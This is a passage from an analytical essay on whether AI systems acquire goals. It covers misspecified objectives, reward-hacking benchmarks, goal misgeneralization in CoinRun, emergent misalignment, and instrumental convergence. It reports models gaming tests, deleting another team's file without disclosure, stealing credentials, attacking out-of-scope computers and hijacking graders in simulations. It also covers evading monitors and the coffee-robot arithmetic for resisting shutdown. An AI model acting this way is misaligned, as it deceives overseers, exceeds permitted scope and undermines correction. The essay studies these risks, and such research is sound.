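A hidden process inside the network might still give innocent explanations while steering the answers that matter. Bengio and colleagues reply that this process would have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare. This reply relies on the same claim about R, which is no more certain here than it was for the 50 wrong answers.

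The guarantees also require engineers to train the predictor from scratch, which is expensive. LawZero plans to start with small models and existing ones that it trains further on marked text. Bengio said that for early versions "probably the math doesn't apply," but he thought they would probably be fine anyway. He may be right, but the evidence would have to come from experiments, not from the theorem. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and fear it will come too late to matter. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying several approaches at once, and that he doesn't see a better one.

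### LeCun's objection

In a public exchange with Bengio in February 2026, before the mathematics was published, LeCun said that no system can do anything useful without an objective. LeCun had by then left Meta and was executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). Bengio answered that he was targeting implicit goals, which a system acquires without anyone choosing them.

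The Scientist AI has an objective, J, but it is supposed to lack goals. LeCun seems to have used "objective" for something different, which a system consults while it acts. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants systems that plan their actions "so as to fulfill an objective." A predictor has no such objective, but it can still be useful, as weather forecasts are.

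LeCun's case is stronger for tasks that require action. A forecast alone can't repair a machine, and a person or system has to decide what the forecast is for. Bengio's planned agent would therefore take a goal from its user and check each action against a safety goal. This is close to LeCun's own design, which uses written objectives with guardrails.

LeCun and Bengio would still disagree about what to worry about first. LeCun concentrates on writing the right objective and guardrails, while Bengio focuses on the component that predicts what an action will do, because every guardrail relies on it.

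## Whether the objective engineers write is the one they want

LeCun's version of the no-goals reply relies on engineers to write good objectives, because his machines would carry out whatever their cost module favours. Someone could accept nearly everything else he says and still object to this reliance. Even a machine that has no drives, picked up no goals in training and pursues exactly the objective in its code can do harm if that objective is misspecified, meaning that it differs from what its engineers wanted.

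### A ranker that works as designed

Suppose a program chooses which of two items to put at the top of a website, with the objective of maximizing clicks. Item A gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it, and it benefits them. Item B gets clicks from 15%, and it harms them. The program shows B because it gets more clicks.

If each click on A does one unit of good and each click on B does one unit of harm, showing B to 1,000 people does 150 units of harm. A cruder ranker that showed each item to half the viewers would get fewer clicks (125) but would do only 25 units of net harm. Improving the ranker therefore gets the company more clicks but leaves people worse off. Engineers could subtract a penalty for harm, but then they would have to measure harm, which is much harder than counting clicks.

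The ranker isn't much of an agent, since it displays items that people are free to ignore. Karnofsky's tool AI can therefore have the same problem if it ranks options by the wrong quantity. Bengio's predictor is less prone to it because its training target is the probability that a statement is true, though his guardrail still needs a description of harm. Hawkins's map avoids the problem until somebody uses it.

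A 2020 Quanta Magazine article described a real case involving YouTube's recommendation system, which was designed to maximize viewing time. Around 2018, computer scientists and users noticed that it seemed to do so by recommending ever more extreme videos. One researcher watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies and was then offered white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Videos about jogging led her to videos about ultramarathons. A few examples can't show how many people the system radicalized, but its engineers presumably didn't want it to recommend Holocaust denial to anyone.

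Safeguards can be misspecified too. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told the magazine that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped in the street. Its programmers had told it to avoid collisions, and it was stopping for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

### The Facebook case

LeCun and Russell argued about a similar case in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). LeCun offered Facebook, his employer at the time, as an example of how people fix objectives. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over content directly from publishers.

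Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun had said that only stupid people would give a super-powerful machine a bad objective. Russell answered that Facebook had done so. Its platform was not especially clever, but it had enormous power because so many people used it for so long each day. He was glad the company had been able to reset the objective, but assumed the platform was still maximizing another fixed one.

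LeCun called the story unremarkable, since societies revise their laws and contracts in the same way.

The facts support both men, because a company can make a mistake and then correct it. By LeCun's account, Facebook abandoned at least two criteria. Its engineers weren't stupid, so this counts against his claim that only incompetent people would choose badly. But the company made the changes, and its software didn't resist them.

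Neither man estimated the harm done before the correction. Suppose a bad objective seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month. On a platform with two billion users, that is 200,000 people a month, and 4.8 million if the company takes two years to change it.

Russell also compared the problem to what economists call externalities, which are harms a company causes that its own accounts leave out. Governments can measure air pollution and tax it, but he thought it would be much harder to put a price on the harm a recommender might do by manipulating what people believe and want.

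### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective does serious damage. In their model, a person's overall satisfaction, or utility (U), increases with each of L features of the world. Resources are limited, and lowering any one feature frees resources for the others. Engineers write only J of the L features into the machine's objective, which serves as a proxy for U. The machine raises this proxy as far as the resources allow.

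Their example is a content recommender. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity isn't easy either, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

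Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7, for a total of 16. As the recommender raises revenue and engagement, the total rises too, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5, and then falls. When the proxy peaks, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, so the total is about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

The loss is small here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. If an omitted feature can keep falling, the loss can grow without limit. Suppose the first extra unit of revenue is worth 8 to us, the next 4, the next 2, and so on. Each unit also lowers well-being by one unit, and those losses harm us by 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. After two units we are 9 better off. After four, the gains and losses cancel. After ten, we are about 1,007 worse off, but continuing would still raise the recommender's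 proxy, which counts only revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Whichever features the engineers include in the proxy, maximizing it will eventually push utility down to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

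Even in the state with the highest proxy value among those we would accept, the machine can raise the proxy by lowering an omitted feature a little further and using the freed resources for a feature the proxy includes. The state with the highest proxy value overall is therefore always one we would not accept.

The theorem doesn't cover every flawed objective. The damage may never happen if the machine stops early, as the recommender could have done at 20, or if the omitted features can't fall far. The theorem also rests on the assumption that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources, which isn't always true. If users left the site when they were miserable, for example, a recommender maximizing ad revenue would have a reason to keep them at least fairly content.

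Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up can prevent the damage. One is to have the machine keep every omitted feature exactly as it was, so that gains in a suitable proxy are real gains. This is hard to arrange, because the machine would have to leave alone a long list of things nobody wrote down.

The other change, LeCun's, is to keep revising the objective. People would watch the results and regularly rewrite it to include whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. If it might waste resources, the only way to be certain of avoiding a loss is to switch it off immediately.

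The theorem is therefore an argument against writing an objective once and never changing it, which LeCun didn't recommend in 2019. It is more of a problem for his 2022 design, in which nobody can modify the hardwired part of the cost function.

An objective can include everything engineers care about and still fail because it gives one thing slightly too much weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can pursue its real goal or stay at a stage that is useful only as a means to it. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 50 turns, an average of 2 points a turn. If engineers mistakenly award 5 points for each turn spent at the intermediate stage, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. The example was built to produce this result, so it shows that a small error can ruin an objective, but not how often this happens.

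### How often AI models cheat

Researchers now measure a related problem, "reward hacking," in which an AI passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. For example, a programming agent might tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company runs each variant five times.

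OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The estimates are rough (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be noise.

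In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space on storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. As with the content recommender, a measure that counts only free disk space leaves out the effect on the other team.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them cheated at least once, according to the Chinese article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI didn't prompt any of the models to cheat. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked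 computers that weren't part of the task.

Telling a model not to cheat can reduce cheating without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instruction listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the instructions. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

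These results are stronger evidence about today's language models, which LeCun also considers unsafe, than about his design. A model may ignore an instruction in its prompt, whereas his guardrails would be part of the calculation that selects every action. But engineers would still have to define cheating for the cost module. If they penalized only web searches, the system could probe the infrastructure instead.

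### What correction depends on

The same measurements also support LeCun, because they show that developers can reduce cheating. The most capable models are among the most honest, so cheating isn't an unavoidable result of making AI more capable. The cheating rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. AISI likewise concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, and not only on how capable it is. Even a paragraph of instructions removed about three quarters of the cheating in Kouremetis's experiment.

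LeCun's answer still depends on someone noticing the error. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of the tasks that models passed without special instructions. The two studies counted different things, but anyone relying on the lower figure would have seen little to correct. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases, and models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked.

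Complicated cheating appears easier to detect. The non-profit evaluator METR (2025) gave models clues and had an automated monitor read their written reasoning. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for the monitor to tell that the model had used it. The monitor could still miss a simple shortcut that needs no written reasoning.

Engineers may notice an error too late to undo the damage. Facebook could change its ranking system in 2017, but it couldn't take back what people had already read. In groups of AI agents, a cheat may spread even after it has been caught. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected." In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those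 with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Somebody must also be willing to make the correction. In the click example, the company loses a third of its clicks if it replaces item B with item A. Facebook gave up measures that had presumably served it well, so companies sometimes accept such losses. But Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 debate, pointed to strong pressures to make money from AI before it is safe enough. A regulator could order the change if it could show that the objective was doing harm.

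Finally, the machine has to allow the correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regular revision depends on this, and Russell's alternative to a fixed objective is meant to give the machine a reason to allow it. Quanta Magazine illustrates his idea with a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks first, Harriet turns the room down whenever its value is negative, which is 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the room is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

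Robbie therefore does better by letting Harriet overrule it. Russell and his colleagues proved that this holds in general unless the robot is certain what she would decide. A robot with a fixed objective has no such uncertainty, so it has nothing to gain by asking, even if the objective is wrong.

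## Whether training produces goals that nobody wrote

The advice not to build goals into AI assumes that goals are parts that engineers can install or leave out. This is true of the route planner, whose penalty for tolls is a single line of code. A language model has no such line, and engineers can't find a goal by reading its weights or remove a goal by deleting a few weights.

Training could give a system goals that nobody wrote in two ways. A system that learns to imitate human writing may pick up the motives of the people who wrote it. Reinforcement learning may strengthen some inner process that earned a high score in training but aims at something the engineers didn't want. Bengio and colleagues point out that the second can happen even if the engineers specified the goal perfectly.

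### The agent that ran past the coin

The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

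The written objective was correct, since it rewarded only the coin. But on the training levels, running right earned as much as seeking the coin and was apparently easier to learn. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the test included a baseline agent, which got the coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did barely better, perhaps only because it had learned not to get stuck or fall into lava.

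Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the "critic," the part of the system that estimates how well things are going, gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The engineers had not asked for the part that chose actions to go right, or for the critic to value the wall, but training produced both.

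In another of their games, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, much as Byrnes feared a robot might keep valuing an oxygen machine after the machine stopped helping the colony.

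These results depend on only a modest definition of "goal." Langosco and colleagues define an agent's goal as whatever reward it appears to be maximizing when it acts competently in a new situation. They also propose testing whether the behaviour fits an agent pursuing some objective better than a "device" following fixed rules. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program was an agent when it kept going to its target's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complicated settings. Levine adds that behaviour alone can't settle what a system's goal is, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. An agent that runs past a coin may not want coins, or it may want them and be wrong about where they are.

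More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and an agent that always runs right hits a moved coin half the time. Its average score across the training levels is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9, against 10 for an agent that seeks the coin. A 1% difference in score was apparently enough to change what the agent learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

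This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to vary because they had built the misleading correlation into the training themselves. Engineers training a general-purpose agent would have to guess which of the many things that accompany success in training the agent might learn to pursue instead of the intended goal.

### What a reward does

In 2022, Alex Turner used a similar point to criticize people who worry about AI. Many of them assumed that an agent trained with rewards would end up wanting reward, and would therefore try to seize control of whatever supplied it. Turner argued that a reward only strengthens the computations that led to it.

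Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's processing at that moment is presumably about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens that processing. Nobody expects the robot to become devoted to the colour of the walls, and Turner saw no better reason to expect it to become devoted to the button. If the robot later worked out what the button did, it would have no reason to press it, because pressing it doesn't put rubbish in the bin.

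Turner's argument removes one reason for expecting disaster, but it also undermines the claim that AI will have only the goals we choose. If a reward doesn't make a system want the reward, it doesn't make the system want what the engineers intended either. Rewarding helpful answers strengthens whatever produced them, which might be concern for the user, a habit of flattery, or a habit of guessing what the grader likes. Levine writes that a theory able to predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance, which implies that engineers don't have one yet.

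*When is reward ever the optimization target* records an important objection by Gwern Branwen, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner was writing about methods that use rewards to adjust an agent's habits, but a system that searches for the plan with the best score does aim at the score, because it uses the score to choose among plans.

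LeCun's design is of this second kind, so its goal can more plausibly be said to come from engineers than any language model's can. The engineers could still write the wrong objective, and the trainable part of the design's cost module could fail as the CoinRun critic did.

### Learning from people who want things

Language models learn to imitate before they receive any rewards. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a model that had only learned to continue text. The model was given a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been trying to get the same job for months. The model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference. To predict this, it needed some representation of what David wanted.

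A model can represent a motive without having it, just as a novelist can write a jealous character without being jealous. But according to Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developers then refine one of the characters the model can play, a helpful "Assistant." Users mostly interact with this character. Its goals come partly from the developers and partly from the people, fictional characters and machines in the training text.

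Marks and colleagues describe a test in which somebody began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI taking over the world. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. The test shows that a model can fill in a goal from text it was trained on when something in the context calls for one. It doesn't show that Claude has a secret goal, because the tester supplied the idea of one.

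### From bad code to wishing people harm

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues brought out an unpleasant character in language models just by fine-tuning them on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then behaved badly on general questions unrelated to code, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Marks and colleagues report that such training leads a model to express desires to harm humans or take over the world.

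In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the effect depended on what the insecure code implied about whoever would write it, not on the flaws alone.

Marks and colleagues explain this as a kind of inference, in which training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. To illustrate how quickly this could work with invented numbers, suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being helpful and 1% to its being malicious. A helpful programmer slips an unrequested security flaw into 1% of tasks, and a malicious one into 90%. After training on one flawed answer, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 48%. After two, it is about 99%. If the user asks for flawed code,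 both characters are equally likely to supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the explanation makes a correct prediction. When researchers reword the training prompts to explicitly request insecure code, a technique they call "inoculation prompting," the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned.

Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that they call "misaligned persona" features. One, which they associate with a toxic character, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

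*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common repairs can hide the problem, leaving a model that misbehaves only when something in the context triggers it. Asking the model about itself may help. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that earlier work found a correlation between how harmfully these models behave and how they assess themselves.

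Someone defending the no-goals reply could object that Betley's team did put something bad into the model. But what they put in was bad code, and the resulting model talked about taking over the world. The study is good evidence that narrow training can change a model's general character. It doesn't show that the model acquired a goal, in the sense of an outcome it reliably brings about, because talking about world domination isn't the same as steering towards it.

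### What a model learns from cheating

Cheating is a more realistic source of trouble than training on deliberately insecure code, because nobody sells a model trained that way, and models can discover cheating for themselves during ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a model that learns one shortcut may then learn more generally to pursue whatever the evaluator rewards. A November 2025 study from Anthropic linked cheating in the company's own training environments to broader misbehaviour, and its researchers published a larger experiment in August 2026.

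In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an early version of a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. They wanted to see what might happen if a company made no serious effort to prevent cheating. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in tests. Afterwards, in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it stole credentials, tried to fetch the answers to its test and tried to hijack the program that graded it. In another simulation, its instructions prohibited attacks on anything outside the exercise, but it attacked outside computers even after describing them as real. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when it predicted that this would satisfy a grader.

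LeCun said the agents in the real incident were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. Hacker-Opus did things its instructions had ruled out. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, though no engineer had asked it to want either.

But the goal was narrow. Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving wouldn't have earned more reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. A model without long-term goals can still do serious damage during a single task. The attacks were all simulated, though, and the researchers call cheating in training only a "plausible risk factor" for the real incidents.

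*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker form of the same tendency in a model that nobody had set out to corrupt. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward one style of code while OpenAI's leaders prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the first style.

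Suppose the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%. The 50-point difference measures how strongly the model sides with the grader. The difference would be zero for a model that ignored both authorities and negative for one that followed the leaders.

As reinforcement learning went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their sensitivity to other authorities stayed comparatively flat. In one test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish its work. Late in training, whether the model kept the promise depended far more on what it believed graders rewarded than it had early in training. To check the method, the team also measured an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat. It scored 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

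Here, saying a model has a "goal" means that changing its beliefs about what graders want changes what it does. Højmark and colleagues changed those beliefs and saw the behaviour change, which is stronger evidence than a model's remarks about graders. This doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they don't claim that it does.

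Language models have changed Turner's position a little. He had argued that an agent couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. He now accepts that language models already have that concept from the text they were trained on, so further training could strengthen thoughts about reward. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. Hacker-Opus, which was willing to tamper with its own reward function, is close to a counterexample, though its makers chose environments where cheating would earn reward.

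Betley suggests a different interpretation in *RL creates split personas* (2026). The model may have several characters for different situations, rather than one that tries to please graders. When cheating earns a reward in a difficult coding task, training pushes the model towards both a general lesson, that cheating is fine, and a specific one, that cheating is fine in tasks like this. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the specific one. The model then behaves well in conversation but badly in hard coding tasks.

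Betley's example is Claude Mythos 5, which noted during one of the real incidents that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if the model was on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the authorities certifying its connections. Betley thinks training may have rewarded that conclusion, since a model can gain by deciding that nothing is real and rarely loses by it. If he is right, no amount of good training will make a model reliably safe while other parts of its training reward cheating. He says his account is far from proven.

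### Do a model's answers add up to preferences?

The experiments so far looked for particular goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences in general. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot," and asked 23 models which they would prefer in each of many pairs.

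If a model chose at random, its answers about any three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time (for example, A over B, B over C, and C over A). The largest models' answers did so less than 1% of the time.

The team also tried to describe each model's answers with a "utility function," which gives every outcome a number. In their version, each outcome x has an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

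P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This description fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest also tended to follow it when answering freely. Asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

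Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, the larger models strongly disfavored gaining power by force. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that they would actively resist.

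A sceptic can reply that the models were only choosing between the letters A and B, and that such choices depend on how the question is presented. To allow for this, the team asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose a model picks x 90% of the time when x comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, which counts as a mild preference for x. But changing the order shifted the rate by 60 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to what the model would do on any one occasion. Larger models were more consistent when the team varied a question, which answers part of the objection.

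The effect of a question's wording is harder to remove by averaging. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, but they treat its answers to thousands of indirect comparisons as revealing its real values. One could equally say that the model answers the two kinds of question differently, and that neither answer is better evidence of what it wants. The researchers also calculated the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives from curves fitted to the model's answers, and the model never made that trade itself.

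"Preference" here means a consistent ranking, which is weaker than a goal. A list of hotels sorted by rating is consistent, because it contains no cycles, but it has no goals. The study shows that training gave models consistent rankings that nobody wrote. To show that these are goals, someone would have to find that the same rankings guide the models' actions.

### Does it matter if it is only a character?

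Consistent answers don't show whether a model has values of its own or is playing a character who has them, because a well-written character is consistent too. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences resemble one another, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. That fits fairly well with the idea that the models are all playing the same stock character.

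Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views of what lies behind the Assistant character. In one, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. In the other, the network is like a computer running a simulation, and only the simulated Assistant has aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

Whether a goal belongs to the model itself or to a character it is playing matters for predicting what the model will do. A character can change with the context, so a patient, hidden plan is less likely than it would be if the model had goals of its own. The distinction matters less to anyone the model harms. If a model playing a ruthless hacker has access to a real computer network, any credentials it steals are real. The role-playing interpretation is therefore a better reply to claims about an AI's hidden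 goals than to claims about what it might do.

Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI to the training text. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it did so in German, though the training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing this. If writing about an assistant can shape how a model plays it, developers can influence the assistant's character on purpose, and anyone whose writing about AI ends up in the training data can influence it unintentionally.

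### Trying to leave goals out

A language model can therefore have goals that nobody wrote. This most weakens the claim that AI will have only the goals we choose, at least where engineers try to instil those goals by training. It also affects Karnofsky's tool AI if the tool is a trained network, because training can give it wants that aren't in its instructions. The more modest claim that AI will lack animal drives holds up better. Even Hacker-Opus, which learned to pursue reward almost regardless of the consequences, showed no sign of caring about its own survival. Models could still pick up a concern for survival by imitation, the danger that Bengio's marked text is meant to reduce.

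Hawkins could reply that he never proposed building such machines. A system that learned only from touching cups would have no human motives to imitate. But if its builders then used rewards to train it to do useful work, it could learn the wrong goal as easily as the CoinRun agent did.

Engineers can reduce unwanted goals by making training more varied, using inoculation prompts and removing environments that reward cheating. Anthropic tentatively credits updated training environments for better behaviour in its most recent model. But the company admits that its tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. Qi and colleagues report that it is also very hard to tell from ordinary evaluations that Hacker-Opus is misaligned.

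Højmark and colleagues explain that such tests can fail because a model whose goal is to do the right thing and a model whose goal is to get a good grade can behave identically while a grader is watching. Punishing bad behaviour may then teach the second model only that graders have become stricter. The CoinRun agent would likewise have passed any number of tests in which the coin was at the end of the level.

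## Whether harmless goals lead to self-preservation and power-seeking

Suppose engineers write down exactly the harmless goal they want, and training gives the system that goal and no other. The system might still resist being switched off, or gather more money and computing power than anyone intended, because doing so would help it achieve that goal.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom made it in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the instrumental goals they had in mind. The most obvious is staying switched on. Another is keeping the original goal, since a machine whose goal is to make more paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Money, information and computing power also help with most goals. Bostrom called this pattern "instrumental convergence" because very different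 goals lead to the same subgoals. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) quotes his example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom thought it would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats, which might include people.

None of this requires a drive, so the argument is mainly a problem for people who expect AI to have only the goals we choose. It doesn't apply to Hawkins's map or Karnofsky's tool if they really have no goals.

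### The coffee robot's arithmetic

Stuart Russell's coffee robot is the simplest case. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else matters to it. There is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot can prevent this at a cost of c, which covers the time and effort involved. Its two options are then worth

not interfering: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
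interfering: 1 − c.

The robot interferes whenever c, the amount it loses by interfering, is below 0.05. If it loses 0.01 by locking the kitchen door, it locks the door and expects 0.99. In the version Russell gave in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the robot loses nothing by interfering, so it interferes if there is any chance of a shutdown.

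LeCun's answer was to add safeguard terms to the objective, and in this model they work. If engineers subtract 0.1 for interfering, the robot expects at most 0.9 from interfering and leaves the person alone. Any penalty above 0.05 is enough, even when interfering has no other drawback. So the model shows that a goal can lead a machine to resist shutdown when the objective contains nothing to discourage it, but not that every goal does.

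But the penalty covers only the kinds of interference the designers listed. If they penalized disabling the person and covering the switch, the robot could still lock the door. If they added locking the door to the list, it could take a route the person can't follow. Boudry's suggested clause doesn't need a list, because it cuts the reward to zero if a system resists shutdown in any way. But a person or program then has to recognize resistance, and it isn't obvious whether a long detour counts.

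The penalty also has to grow with the stakes. A trading program that stands to earn $10 million and faces the same 5% risk of shutdown would gain $500,000 on average by removing that risk, so a penalty worth $1,000 would be too small to prevent this.

Engineers could try giving the robot full credit for the coffee whenever a person switches it off. It would then score 1 for leaving the switch alone and 1 − c for interfering, so it would never gain by interfering. But if walking to the kitchen lowers its score by 0.02, it scores 0.98 for doing its job and 1 for being switched off at once, which gives it a reason to provoke someone into switching it off.

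The most the robot will give up to prevent a shutdown is the chance of the shutdown multiplied by what it would lose. A system that values nothing beyond its present answer loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards, so it has no incentive to prevent the shutdown (0.05 × 0 = 0). Bengio is trying to build a predictor like this, and Karnofsky assumed that a tool would already be like this. The incentive returns if somebody uses the predictor to search for plans that complete a long task, because a plan that someone can interrupt is less likely to succeed.

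### Counting reward functions

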